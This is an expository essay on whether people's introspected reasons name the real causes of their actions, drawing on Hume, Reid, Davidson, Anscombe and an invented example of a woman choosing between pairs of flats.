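# Whether Introspected Reasons Reveal the Actual Causes of Action

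## What it means for a stated reason to be the cause

People explain most of what they do by giving reasons, and they usually think they know those reasons by introspection. If a woman tells a friend that she chose her flat because it is quiet, few people would ask her for evidence. But philosophers have disputed how reliable such answers are since at least David Hume in the eighteenth century, and psychologists have tested them experimentally since the 1970s. Psychologists have found people who give fluent, sincere reasons for choices that something else seems to have determined, as well as people who describe their own choices with considerable accuracy.

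Her answer could be a claim about what is good in a flat or about what moved her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) defines a normative reason as one that counts in favour of an action, and a motivating reason as the consideration for which a person acted. Quiet counts in favour of a flat whoever rents it, but it is this woman's motivating reason only if she took the flat because of it. The two kinds of reason can differ. In the encyclopedia's example, the good reason for a sugar tax is that it will reduce child obesity, but a corrupt Chancellor introduces it to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. A motivating reason can also be false, as when Othello kills Desdemona for an infidelity that never happened. Similarly, if the woman viewed her flat during a rail strike and trains normally run under the window, she may still have acted on "it is quiet".

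A factor is an actual cause of her choice if changing it while keeping the rest the same would have changed the choice. In the rail strike case, the factor is how quiet the flat seemed to her. This definition follows a family of theories on which changing a cause is a way to change its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* shows why the rest must stay the same. Low air pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm, so the two occur together, but moving the needle by hand doesn't affect the weather. A deliberate change can also mislead if it does two things at once. Patients may recover after a doctor gives them a useless drug, because being treated has a placebo effect. The change therefore has to be "surgical", affecting the outcome only through the factor in question. Philosophers have long argued over whether motivating reasons are causes.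 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002) says the dominant view is that they explain action causally in some way. On that view, an experiment could show that the woman is wrong about why she chose as she did.

If quiet did affect a woman's choice, she might know this by introspection or by self-inference. Introspection is learning about one's own mind in a way that is not open to an observer of one's behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) adds the condition, ignored in everyday usage, that the process must concern what is going on in the mind now or a moment ago. If she explains in June a choice she made in March, she is at best remembering something she once introspected. Self-inference is working out one's own motives from behaviour, circumstances and general beliefs, as an observer would. For example, someone who notices that she keeps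 driving across town for Thai food can conclude that she likes it. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, a set of experiments on how people choose homes and films, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) compare introspection to hearing a song in one's head, and self-inference to concluding that a song must be playing there because one has been humming it.

To confabulate is to sincerely give a false or ungrounded explanation of one's own act or attitude. A report is grounded when the state it describes causes it, so that changing the state would change the report. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, argues that the definition of confabulation should not require falsehood, since a person without access to the relevant evidence can still be right by accident.

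### Three questions in one answer

Discussions of self-knowledge often run together three questions that the woman's answer raises:

- Does conscious thought cause action at all?
- Does the stated reason name the real cause?
- If it does, is the report grounded, or is it only a lucky or well-informed guess?

Suppose that her brain settles on the quiet flat before she is aware of deciding, and that the experience of deciding changes nothing. Her sensitivity to noise would still have produced the choice, so "because it is quiet" would name the cause even though her conscious thoughts about quiet had no effect. She might instead sign after a week of conscious thinking in which a thought about the rent settled the matter, and then forget that it did. Her stated reason would then be wrong even though conscious thought caused the action.

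Making a flat noisier cannot show whether conscious thought causes action, because it changes both the woman's conscious thoughts about noise and every unconscious process that responds to noise. Some unconscious process might produce both the felt intention (the conscious experience of deciding or being about to act) and the act, without either causing the other, just as a drop in air pressure both lowers a barometer's reading and brings a storm. An old view called volitionalism holds that a conscious act of willing makes the arm move. *Action* points out that one can accept that some inner activity starts the movement without accepting that this activity is conscious in the way volitionalists claim.

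Knowing one's attitudes is also different from knowing what they caused. Even Nisbett and Wilson, whose *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) is the usual starting point for doubts about self-explanation, allowed that people know their own attitudes and current sensations with near certainty. They denied only that people can observe the processes behind them. The woman may be quite sure that she likes quiet and have no idea whether that determined what she did.

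*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that sceptics mistake the target of introspection, which is the decision process itself and not its psychological causes. The objection has some force. A person may report correctly that she compared two flats, thought about trains and felt relieved when she picked one, without knowing why the trains mattered so much to her. But if she says she chose the flat because it was quiet, she is claiming not only that she had those thoughts but also that the quiet made a difference to her choice, which can be tested.

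### Ten pairs of flats

In this invented example, an agent shows a woman ten pairs of flats, one flat at a time, and she picks one from each pair. The flats differ in noise, rent, light and distance from work. Her choices follow a rule she could not state. The quieter flat gets 3 points, the one she sees second gets 1, and rent, light and distance together favour one flat or the other by a margin that varies from pair to pair. She takes the flat with more points. When the agent asks how she chose, she says she went for the quiet ones.

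In the first round she takes the quieter flat in nine pairs out of ten. In the second round she sees the same ten pairs with only the noise levels swapped within each pair, and she changes her choice in seven. In the other three, one flat was so far ahead on rent, light and distance that noise made no difference. She had taken the quieter flat in two of those three, so the first count made noise look slightly more important than it was. In the third round the noise levels return to those of the first round and only the order of viewing changes. She changes her choice in two pairs.

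In one of those two pairs, the quieter flat is 2.5 points worse on everything else. She saw it last in the first round, so it won by 1.5 points (3 + 1 − 2.5). With the order swapped, the other flat gets the point for being last, and the quieter flat loses by 0.5 (3 − 1 − 2.5). With the noise swapped instead, it loses by 4.5 (−3 + 1 − 2.5). Either change reverses the choice, so noise and order were both actual causes of it. Both pairs that depended on order are also among the seven that depended on noise, so the counts can't be read as each factor's share of the credit.

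The woman in the example always makes the same choice when nothing has changed, but real people waver, so an experimenter would have to repeat the ten pairs unaltered to see how many choices change anyway. Each swap would also have to change only the feature being tested, whereas moving a flat to a quieter street also changes the light and the walk to work.

Suppose two more women, Ines and Ruth, choose from the same ten pairs and give the same explanation. Ines gives 3 points for quiet and nothing for the order of viewing. Ruth gives nothing for quiet and 3 points to the flat she sees last.

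| Chooser (invented) | Took the quieter flat | Choices changed by swapping noise | Choices changed by swapping order | "I went for the quiet ones" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | 9 of 10 | 7 | 2 | True but incomplete |
| Ines | 9 of 10 | 7 | 0 | True, with nothing about order left out |
| Ruth | 7 of 10 | 0 | 7 | False |

Ruth took the quieter flat in seven pairs largely because the agent happened to show it last in six of the ten. Both Ruth and a friend who looked only at her choices might well believe her explanation.

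### False, incomplete and ungrounded reports

Ruth's report is false because no change in the noise would have changed her choice. This is a different error from being wrong about the flats. Bortolotti separates the two errors with three imaginary shoppers, based on an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson. Each shopper has taken the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and claims to have chosen the brightest. Sylvia chose the pair because she believed it was the brightest, so she is wrong about the stockings but right about her reason. Position caused Roberto's choice, and he thought of brightness only when someone asked, so he is the one who confabulates. Position also caused Swati's choice, but she takes "why?" as a request to justify it and offers what would be a good reason. Her justification is poor, since the stockings are identical, but she was not trying to describe a cause,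 so an experimenter who counts her answer as failed introspection has misread it. Bortolotti thinks Roberto's case is the most plausible reading of the real experiment, but does not rule out that some participants were like Sylvia or Swati.

Incompleteness is a milder fault and a common one, since people seldom list everything that moved them. *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a person who vacuums early in the morning both because there will be no time later and because the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. That person may mention only the first reason. Someone could also have both reasons in mind but act on only one, so a list of all the reasons a person had could include some that did not cause the action. The woman with the flats left out the order of viewing, which decided two of her choices. This omission does not make "I went for the quiet ones" untrue, but she would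 have been wrong to say that the order made no difference.

So a cause outside a person's awareness can operate alongside the reason they give, as in the woman's choices, where the two add up. The hidden cause can also act through the stated reason. Bortolotti allows that the position of a pair of stockings might make it stand out and so look brighter, in which case the shopper does choose it for its brightness. A flat might seem quieter because the woman has just come from a noisy one. Her stated reason would then be correct but incomplete, because she would not know where the impression of quiet came from. An experimenter could test for this by having her rate the noise at each viewing and checking whether the ratings shift with the order. In both cases, finding a hidden influence does not refute the stated reason unless there is also evidence that the stated reason made no difference,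 such as the zero in Ruth's row.

Ines is a harder case because everything she says is correct, yet we still can't tell from the counts how she came to say it. Nisbett and Wilson describe a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. They suspect that he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, found a plausible answer, and quickly checked that his six worst enemies were not in the room. Ines may have reasoned in much the same way, that people like quiet flats and these were quiet. If so, she would have given the same answer even if noise had played no part in her choice, as it played none in Ruth's. Both women could have reached their answer this way, though only Ines's was correct.

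Asking whether the report would change if the state changed largely settles this, but the report could also change through self-inference alone. If Ines stopped caring about noise, her choices would change, and she might notice this and change her explanation too. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than the guesses of observers given a general description of the situation. Morris and colleagues made the comparison stricter by showing observers the chooser's actual choices and paying them for accuracy.

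Neither result of this comparison is decisive. If observers do as well as the chooser, her accuracy can be explained without introspection, though she may still have used it. If she does better, she may be drawing on private memories of earlier flats. Morris and colleagues accept this last point. They suggest changing how people choose, using a method whose effect those people could not have predicted, and then checking whether their reports change to match. If Ines's report is grounded, she should stop giving noise as a reason as soon as it stops mattering to her, before she has any new choices to look back on.

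Careful self-inference is very different from Roberto's story about the stockings because it rests on real evidence, even though the state does not directly produce the report. The word "confabulation" fits best when an explanation is false, or when it comes neither from the state nor from good evidence.

The philosophers' arguments come first, followed by brain-timing studies, which bear on whether conscious thought causes action. Experiments that plant an influence and comparisons of stated with measured priorities can show whether the stated reason names the cause. Evidence on whether a report is grounded comes from neurological patients who explain acts they did not start, experiments that secretly switch a person's choice, and comparisons with observers. Versions of the tests for cause and grounding also apply to AI systems.

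## Hume on the feeling of willing and the motives behind action

David Hume distinguished the feeling of acting from knowledge of what caused the action. In *Of liberty and necessity*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he defines the will as "the internal impression we feel and are conscious of" when we knowingly start a bodily movement or a new thought. By "impression" he means anything felt or sensed directly, as opposed to an idea, which is a later copy of it in thought. He thinks this impression, like pride or love, is impossible to define and needs no definition. The will in this sense is much the same as felt intention, and the definition leaves open whether the feeling causes anything.

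### Looking for power in the feeling

Hume took up that question in 1748, in *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion*, the seventh section of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*. He wanted to know where people get the idea of one thing making another happen. Since he held that every idea copies an earlier impression, there ought to be an impression of power behind this one. Watching billiard balls doesn't supply it, because people see only one ball striking and the other moving. The mind is the obvious place left to look. People move their arms whenever they like, and as they do so they can seem to feel the will's power over the arm.

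Hume argues that anyone who perceived the power in a cause could say what effect would follow without ever having seen it happen. A person who felt the will's power over his arm would therefore know, before ever trying, that willing the arm to rise would raise it. Hume gives three reasons for thinking that nobody feels this power.

Hume begins with how a mind moves a body. If people could shift mountains by a secret wish, he says, that would be no harder to understand than a thought moving a limb. He argues that anyone who felt this power would have to know how the mind acts on the body, and nobody knows this. This step alone proves little, because a person can feel the warmth of a fire while knowing nothing about combustion, and it isn't clear why one couldn't feel a power in the same partial way. Hume could answer that a feeling which doesn't let us foresee the effect is not a perception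 of power in his sense. That answer is consistent, but it narrows his conclusion to the claim that we lack one very demanding kind of perception.

The second reason is that the will has limits which nobody can explain. It moves the tongue and fingers but not the heart or liver, and people know this only from experience. If they felt a power in the one case and not in the other, they would also know why the boundary falls where it does. Hume then describes a man who has suddenly lost the use of a leg to palsy, or has just lost the leg, and who keeps trying to move it. Hume says this man is as conscious of a power to move the leg as a healthy man is. But the man has no such power, and Hume assumes that consciousness never deceives, so the man cannot really be conscious of power. The same must be true of the healthy man, who feels the same thing.

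Hume cites no actual patient, but if the paralysed man and the healthy man do feel the same, the case shows that the feeling of willing doesn't guarantee movement. It doesn't show that willing has no effect when the leg is healthy. A light switch feels the same whether or not its wire has been cut, yet pressing it still turns on the light when the wire is intact. But neither man can tell from the feeling alone whether his leg will move. This holds even if consciousness can deceive us. We could say that the paralysed man has an illusion of power, but then the healthy man can't tell from the feeling alone that he isn't under the same illusion.

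The third reason comes from anatomy. The will acts on the arm only through muscles, nerves and "animal spirits" (a fine fluid that physiologists of the time placed in the nerves), and perhaps through something smaller still. So when someone wills his arm to rise, the first result is an event he neither intended nor knows about. Hume argues that knowing a power requires knowing its effect, so a person who doesn't know the immediate effect can't know the power. The light switch is again a fair objection, since people know that it works the lamp without knowing the wiring. But the argument still shows how little of the process a person is aware of. Psychologists such as Daniel Wegner later asked whether the felt intention is part of that process at all.

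Hume also considers the feeling of effort, as when a person strains against a heavy object. He doubts that the idea of power can come from this feeling, because people attribute power to many things that involve no effort, including inanimate matter and their own easy movements. He adds that people learn what follows an effort only from experience. He concedes, however, that the feeling of straining "enters very much into" the loose everyday idea of power.

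The same arguments apply to thinking, which matters more for deliberation than moving limbs does. When a person calls up an idea, they feel only that it appears. People have less control over their feelings than over their ideas, and both kinds of control vary in ways nobody could have predicted. Hume observes that people have more control over their thoughts in the morning than in the evening, and before a full meal than after it.

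### Reid's reply

Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume's, thought Hume's search for the origin of our idea of power had started from a bad rule. His reply in *Essays on the Active Powers of the Human Mind* (1788) begins with that rule, the principle that all simple ideas are copies of impressions, which he says Hume held even more strictly than Locke had. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid*, Reid granted that we do not directly perceive an agent's power. But he held that we are conscious of exerting power, and that everyone has some conception of it, whether or not anyone can define the word.

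This is a good reply to Hume's claim about the idea of power. If people plainly have the idea and no impression can be found for it to copy, the rule that ideas copy impressions may be wrong. The reply works less well against the case of palsy, because the paralysed man is also conscious of exerting himself. Reid could say that the man exerts a power and the leg fails to obey. But then a man can learn from his consciousness of exertion only that he is trying, and he has to look at his leg to find out whether it moved.

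Reid's point would not settle anything about motives either. The woman who chose the quiet flat may be fully conscious of having exerted her power to choose, but she cannot learn from this whether the quiet or the rent decided her choice.

### Motives as causes known from experience

Hume holds that motives cause actions, though readers sometimes take him to have shown that they don't. At the end of the same section he defines a cause as an object followed by another, where everything similar to the first is followed by something similar to the second. Motives and actions fit this definition as well as flames and heat do. The next section of the *Enquiry*, *Of Liberty and Necessity*, reuses its title and many of its examples from the *Treatise*. A prisoner who has no money to bribe his gaoler sees that the gaoler's obstinacy holds him as firmly as the walls do, and chooses to work on the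 stone instead. A man who leaves a purse of gold on the pavement at Charing Cross at noon may as well expect it to fly away as to find it there an hour later. Rewards and punishments regularly affect what people do, so the motives they supply "must be esteemed a cause".

Like Donald Davidson two centuries later, Hume therefore counts reasons among the causes of action, but he denies that anyone perceives this causation. He thinks people resist the idea that their actions have causes because they mistakenly think they see a necessary connection between physical events. When they look into themselves and find none, they wrongly conclude that actions must be different.

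Hume also denies that failing to perceive a power shows there is none. The French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche and others had argued that because nobody can find any power in the will, God must move a person's arm each time the person wills it. Hume replies that we understand God's power over bodies no better than our own, so if ignorance were a good reason for rejecting something, it would count equally against power in God.

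The failure to feel a power doesn't show that a person's belief about her motive is unreliable. Nobody feels the power in a billiard ball either, and players still predict very well where the balls will go. But on Hume's account, someone who says "I just know that's why I did it" can't be reporting a causal connection that she perceived. She may feel the desire directly, through introspection, but her claim that it produced the act is a self-inference, in the sense used earlier, based on experience of what such desires usually lead to.

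An inference about one's own motives is then only as good as the experience behind it. Hume defines a cause as an object regularly followed by another, then restates this "in other words" as the condition that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". These are different tests, since a falling barometer is regularly followed by a storm, but the storm would have come even without the barometer. Only the second test matches an actual cause, and regular experience alone can't establish that it is met.

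The invented example of Ruth, who always favoured the flat she saw last, shows how this can mislead someone about herself. She took the quieter flat in seven pairs and the noisier one in three. The *Treatise* says that when evidence is mixed, the mind subtracts the smaller number from the larger and believes with the assurance that remains. That leaves Ruth a margin of four pairs in favour of "I go for the quiet ones". Her conclusion is reasonable given what she has seen, but noise never affected her choices. To discover this, she would need to see many more pairs, with the quiet flat coming first as often as last. People can rarely arrange their lives that way, so they can reason carefully about their motives, as Hume recommends, and still name the wrong cause.

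### The spectator and the feeling of liberty

If a person learns about her motives from experience, someone else with enough experience of her could learn about them too. In the second part of his discussion of liberty in the *Treatise*, Hume says that people may feel free, but "a spectator can commonly infer our actions from our motives and character". When the spectator can't, Hume says, the spectator concludes that he could if he knew every circumstance of our situation and temper.

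Hume explains why people believe that their will has no cause. When they think about an action, their minds pass easily from the motive to the act. While performing it, they feel "something like" looseness, as though they could act either way. If someone denies that they could have acted differently, they try the alternative and find that they can do it. Suppose a host tells his guest that he always takes coffee, and the guest asks for tea to prove him wrong. Hume says that in such demonstrations the wish to show one's liberty has become the motive. The guest notices that he was able to choose tea but overlooks the motive that led him to choose it.

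Hume claims that people can commonly predict one another's actions, and that a perfectly informed spectator could always do so. The first claim is a fair generalisation from ordinary life, although Hume offers only everyday examples for it. The second is an extrapolation with much weaker support, and no failed prediction could count against it, because one can always blame the failure on something the spectator didn't know. Hume argues for it by analogy. A peasant says that a clock stops because it doesn't commonly go right, while a clockmaker finds a grain of dust in it. Similarly, a good-natured person gives a peevish answer because he has toothache or has not had dinner. Hume allows that sometimes nobody, including the person himself, can explain an action, and he compares such cases to the weather, which presumably has steady causes that are hard to find.

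On Hume's account, spectators have to work out a person's motives from her "actions, expressions, and even gestures" before they can predict anything, and he does not say that they know those motives better than she does. Commentators disagree about how far he distrusts the agent's own view. Annette Baier reads him as saying that the agent's viewpoint is self-deceiving. Barry Stroud is puzzled that the agent feels any looseness at all, since she knows her own past as well as anyone and ought to feel her thoughts moving from motive to act just as a spectator's do.

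Wood (2014), in *Hume and the phenomenology of agency*, answers both by noting that one person can hold both positions. Someone walking to the kitchen for coffee may know that his desire for coffee is taking him there and still not feel pushed. On Wood's reading, the looseness is a real feature of acting, but defenders of free will are wrong about what it proves. This fits Hume's text better than Baier's reading does, because Hume describes people who admit that particular motives influenced them and yet can't believe that they had to act as they did. They are mistaken about necessity but may be right about their motives. Wood also notes that a person can draw on a history of her own motives and acts, most of which a spectator lacks. So her inferences about herself should often be better than an observer's, even if she doesn't perceive her motives causing her acts.

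Baruch Spinoza had given a blunter explanation of the same belief in his *Ethics* (1677). He starts from the premise that people are born ignorant of the causes of things but conscious of wanting their own advantage, and infers that they will think themselves free. In a passage in Lander University's *The Reading Selection from The Ethics*, he gives the examples of an infant who believes it freely wants milk, an angry child who believes it freely wants to run away, and a drunken man who believes he freely says things he will regret when sober. According to Spinoza, people think they are free because they know what they are doing but are "unconscious of the causes whereby those actions are determined".

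A person can be ignorant of his motive or of what made that motive so strong. The drunken man may be right that he insulted his friend because he was angry with him, and wrong only in thinking that the wine had nothing to do with it. Spinoza's examples support this second kind of ignorance, and it would take further evidence to show that the man is wrong about his anger too. Hume's explanation, unlike Spinoza's, covers people who know what moved them and can still feel free. Spinoza also denies that the mind can set the body moving, whereas for Hume an act of will that movement regularly follows is as much a cause as anything else.

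### Calm passions that pass for reason

Hume gives better grounds for doubting self-knowledge in what he says about particular motives. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to know what he must pay. Reasoning can show that one thing leads to another, but this affects what a person does only if she already cares about one of them. Hume calls all such caring a passion, however mild, and so concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

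People nevertheless often believe that reason decided the matter. Hume's explanation is that reasoning usually produces no noticeable emotion, and neither do some desires. Kindness to children, love of life and a general wish for what is good can all direct behaviour, yet they are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling or sensation". Because a calm desire feels like reasoning, people mistake one for the other. In *Of the causes of the violent passions*, Hume adds that a passion which has become a settled principle of action commonly stops producing agitation, because habit and its own strength have made everything yield to it. For example, a man who has saved money for thirty years may feel nothing in particular as he turns down an expensive dinner.

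If this is right, the strength of a feeling is a poor guide to the strength of its influence, and people who judge their motives by how vividly they feel them will overrate sudden anger and underrate settled desires. This is a more definite reason for distrust than the argument about power, since we can tell from it which mistakes to expect. But Hume rests it on general observation and gives no way of measuring how often people make these mistakes.

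The mistake may also be smaller than it sounds. Suppose a woman adds up rent and train fares, takes the cheaper flat, and says that she simply worked it out. On Hume's view, a calm desire to have money in hand was moving her all along. When she says she took the flat "because it was cheaper", she correctly gives the consideration she acted on, but she has misdescribed the kind of mental state behind it. Hume also says that "according as our reasoning varies, our actions receive a subsequent variation", so she would have taken the other flat if the sum had come out differently. Changing either the desire or the calculation while keeping the rest fixed would have changed her choice, so by that test both were actual causes. Anyone who thinks that a judgement can move a person without a prior desire will deny that she made any mistake.

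### Motives hidden by vanity

Hume's plainest statement that people can be wrong about their own motives is in *Of Self-love*, the second appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He concedes that "our predominant motive or intention is, indeed, frequently concealed from ourselves" while arguing against the theory that all friendship and public spirit is self-love in disguise, even when the person is unaware of it.

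Hume accepts that our main motive can be hidden from us, but only when it is mixed with other motives that the mind, out of vanity, likes to suppose are stronger. A man who has lost someone who was both a friend and a patron, for example, may flatter himself that he grieves purely out of generous feeling, when part of his grief is for the patronage. Hume denies that a motive has ever been hidden because it was too obscure or complex to notice. A man who grieves for a friend who needed *his* patronage has nothing to gain, and Hume finds it absurd to trace his grief to some refined calculation of an imaginary interest. He compares this to supposing that tiny wheels and springs, like those of a watch, drive a loaded waggon.

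The distinction limits the kind of error to expect. The bereaved man does have generous feelings and they do contribute to his grief, but he misjudges how much they contribute and leaves out another motive. He is more like the woman who forgot to mention the order of viewing than like Ruth, whose stated reason played no part. The hidden motive is an ordinary one that a neighbour might guess. The neighbour could check the guess by asking whether the man grieved less for friends who were just as dear to him but could do nothing for his career.

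Hume's case for ruling out abstruse motives is weaker. He says that in physics the true cause is often surprising, but that in the study of the passions the simplest and most obvious cause is probably the true one. He argues that elaborate thought tends to extinguish emotion, and that animals show kindness without anyone suspecting them of refined self-interest. He also describes a mother who ruins her health nursing a sick child, then dies of grief when the child's death frees her from nursing it. These examples are strong evidence against the theory that all affection is self-love, but much weaker evidence that no motive is ever hidden by its complexity. Hume gives no more evidence for that denial than for his concession that motives are "frequently" hidden.

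Vanity also can't account for every wrong explanation. If it did, the mistakes would all flatter the people who make them. A shopper hardly flatters himself by saying he chose a pair of stockings because it was brighter, when it was identical to the pair on its left. If position made him choose it, he overlooked a cause that was not a motive. Hume's closest example is the toothache behind a peevish answer, a simple cause that the man may feel all day without connecting it with what he said.

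## Later philosophers on reasons, causes and knowing why one acted

Hume counted motives among the causes of action, but by the 1950s many philosophers had given up this view. In an example from *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Gilbert kneels because he has decided to propose to Gertrude. These philosophers would have accepted that explanation but denied that it cites his decision as a cause of his kneeling. Alvarez (2013), in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, traces this consensus to Ryle, Wittgenstein and Wittgenstein's followers, and calls it an exception to what philosophers had believed since at least Descartes. Wittgenstein's followers thought that giving a reason shows what the agent saw in an action, and that understanding this is different in kind from knowing what produced the action. If they were right, an experiment on causes could not show that the woman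 who took the quiet flat is wrong about her reason.

A. I. Melden's main argument for this position started from Hume's view that a cause and its effect are logically independent. A driver's wish to signal a turn does not seem independent of her signalling, because moving her arm would not count as intentional signalling if she had no such wish. Melden concluded that the wish can't cause the signalling. The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought this was a mistake. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his reply, a burn counts as a sunburn only if the sun caused it, yet the sun and the burn are separate things. Two descriptions can be logically connected even when they describe a cause and its effect.

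### Two reasons and one action

In his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", Davidson defended causalism, the view that the reasons for which people act cause their actions. He took a reason to be a pair of mental states, a desire for something and a belief that the action will help to get it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Larry goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut and believes that Gus will give him one. Larry might also want a cream soda and believe that he can get it there. Either pair would make sense of the trip, but Larry goes only for the haircut. Davidson argued that the only way to explain the difference between the two pairs is that the desire for a haircut caused Larry to go and the desire for cream soda did not. Philosophers call the demand for a non-causal explanation "Davidson's Challenge".

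If explaining an action only meant making sense of it, Larry could mention the cream soda and be right. Similarly, a woman may be right that she wanted quiet and that the flat was quiet, but still be wrong about why she took it.

Davidson did not think strict laws connect desires with actions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* gives his example of a man who wants an acorn omelette. The man will generally eat one if he has the chance and no other desire overrides this one, but nobody can tell in advance whether another desire will. So on Davidson's view, "I went because I wanted a haircut" can be true even though nobody knows a law that would predict the trip.

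Several philosophers have tried to meet Davidson's Challenge without appealing to causation, and Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, thinks they have succeeded. Carl Ginet holds that a person's reason for a free action depends on the intention that accompanies it. If Larry goes somewhere intending to get a haircut by going there, he goes for the haircut, whether or not the intention causes the trip. But suppose Ruth, who in the invented example always favoured the flat she saw last, had picked each one intending to get somewhere quiet. Ginet's account would then seem to make "I went for the quiet ones" true, even though she always favoured the last flat.

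George Wilson and Scott Sehon answer that Larry's reason is the purpose of his trip, and that causation can't explain what it is to have a purpose. Löhrer and Sehon identify a person's purpose using conditionals about what she would have done if things had been different. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from them, Mary has two possible reasons for eating asparagus, its taste and its healthiness. She ate it for her health if she would not have eaten it had it been unhealthy, but would have eaten it even if it had not been delicious. This is also the test for an actual cause, although Löhrer and Sehon deny that causal relations make these conditionals true. They and the causalists can still agree that if Mary would have eaten the asparagus whatever it tasted like, she is wrong to say that she ate it because it was delicious. An experimenter can therefore test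 a stated reason without first settling the dispute about causation.

Capraru nevertheless defends causalism with a new argument. People very often do what they have reason to do. This is easy to explain if reasons tend to cause the actions they favour, but otherwise looks like a staggering coincidence. Capraru aims to shift the burden of proof to opponents of causalism, not to refute them conclusively. The argument is persuasive about reasons in general, but it doesn't show that any particular stated reason caused an action. Most of Ruth's choices, for example, fitted a reason that had no effect on them.

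Larry's case also shows that the test for an actual cause can miss the reason someone acted on if a second reason would have led them to do the same thing. Suppose that if Larry had not wanted a haircut, he would have thought of the cream soda and gone to Gus anyway. The haircut was still his reason for going, even though removing his desire for it would have made no difference to whether he went. A friend could look at what Larry does on days when Gus has no cream soda. If he then goes only when he wants a haircut, that is good evidence that wanting a haircut is enough to bring him there.

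Causalists can also deny that reasons are mental states. Alvarez considers someone who waters her plants at dusk because water evaporates quickly in bright sunshine. Her reason is a fact about water, although it could be her reason only if she were aware of it. Alvarez points out that some philosophers accept that "because" is causal here but deny that the reason is itself a mental cause. Her example also shows why people can sound authoritative about their reasons. The gardener may know a great deal about evaporation, but she can't learn from this whether evaporation was why she waited until dusk.

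### The climber who lets go

Davidson himself described a serious problem for causal theories of action. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This belief and desire so unnerve him that his hands loosen. The belief and desire give him a reason to let go, and they cause the rope to slip, but he does not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

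Suppose the climber later says, "I let go because I wanted to be rid of the weight." He would have held on without that want, so it was an actual cause. But if he means that he acted for that reason, he is confessing to something he did not do. A motivating reason must therefore cause the action in the right way, and philosophers have not agreed on what that way is.

Alfred Mele suggested that an intention must cause the action immediately, with nothing like an attack of nerves in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for this. People move their limbs by contracting their muscles, and if those contractions are also actions, then an intention is not the immediate cause of even an ordinary arm movement.

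Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith looked instead at whether the movement responds to circumstances. A climber who was letting go on purpose would release his hands differently if the rope turned out to be sticky, and he would do something else if he noticed that a safety latch fastened it to his hips. A climber whose hands loosened from nerves would not adjust in these ways. Harry Frankfurt similarly argued that it is a mistake to look only at what came before an action, because the agent has to guide it while it is happening. Murray and Henne write in *Introduction to Advances in Experimental Philosophy of Action* that many philosophers eventually agreed that deviant cases are not actions because the movements do not unfold according to a plan.

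A plan also helps with another of Davidson's cases. A man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the enemy to death. The man fired intentionally, but he did not plan for the pigs to trample his enemy.

Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, thinks that philosophers should stop trying to rescue causal theories and start from the idea that control makes something an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed solution, and notes that some philosophers see parallel problems for the rivals of causalism. Still, an experimenter can use the point about responsiveness without a complete theory. A woman might want a quiet flat so badly that anxiety makes her tick the wrong box on a form, which happens to be the box for the quiet flat. Her wish for quiet would then have caused her choice by accident. But the woman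 who saw ten pairs of flats usually changed her choice when the noise levels changed, and a slip of the pen would not keep selecting the quieter flat. People explaining a single past act can seldom check their explanation this way.

### Knowing what one is doing

Elizabeth Anscombe, a follower of Wittgenstein, explained intentional action by the agent's knowledge, where Davidson would explain it by causation. In her book *Intention* (1957) she says that an action is intentional if a special sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, the sense that asks for the agent's reason. She imagines a man who is asked why he is moving his arms up and down and says that he is operating a pump. He is operating it to supply a house with poisoned water, and he wants to kill the people there to bring world peace. If he had answered "I was not aware I was doing that" when asked why he was doing any of these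 things, he would not have been doing that thing intentionally.

Anscombe claims that a person knows what she is doing "without observation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of writing on a board. A person has to look at the board to know what someone else is writing, but not to know what she is writing herself. Philosophers disagree about exactly what "without observation" means, but agree that it at least excludes inference.

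Unlike a witness's knowledge of an event, the man's knowledge of what he is doing is part of what makes his action intentional poisoning. If he had not known about the poison, the same movements would have poisoned the household, but he would not have been poisoning it intentionally. Anscombe also says that when an action does not match what the agent thinks she is doing, "the mistake is in the performance". If a woman means to write "Thursday" and writes "Tuesday", she has to correct the word on the board, not her belief about what she meant to write.

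Critics have asked whether this knowledge is as special as Anscombe thought. People feel where their limbs are and how they are moving, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may be a kind of inner observation. Sarah Paul argues that people infer what they are doing from their intentions, not from watching themselves. A woman who is directly aware that she intends to stand up can conclude that she will stand up, or at least try to, unless she changes her mind. Davidson doubted that a person must know they are doing something to do it intentionally. A man pressing hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies may not know whether the tenth is legible, but if it is, he has made it intentionally.

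Anscombe is most convincing about the aims a person is pursuing at the moment. The man at the pump is guided by his aim, and he would stop if he learned that the house was empty. But suppose he is also paid a wage for filling the tank. He may know that he wants both the wage and the deaths, and still not know which brought him to the pump this morning or whether one alone would have been enough. Knowing the plan of his action does not answer this version of Davidson's Challenge. Ruth has a more basic problem. If she had set out to take quiet flats, taking a noisy one would have been a mistake in the performance, and she would have corrected it when told about the noise. She would not have done so, because noise never affected her choices.

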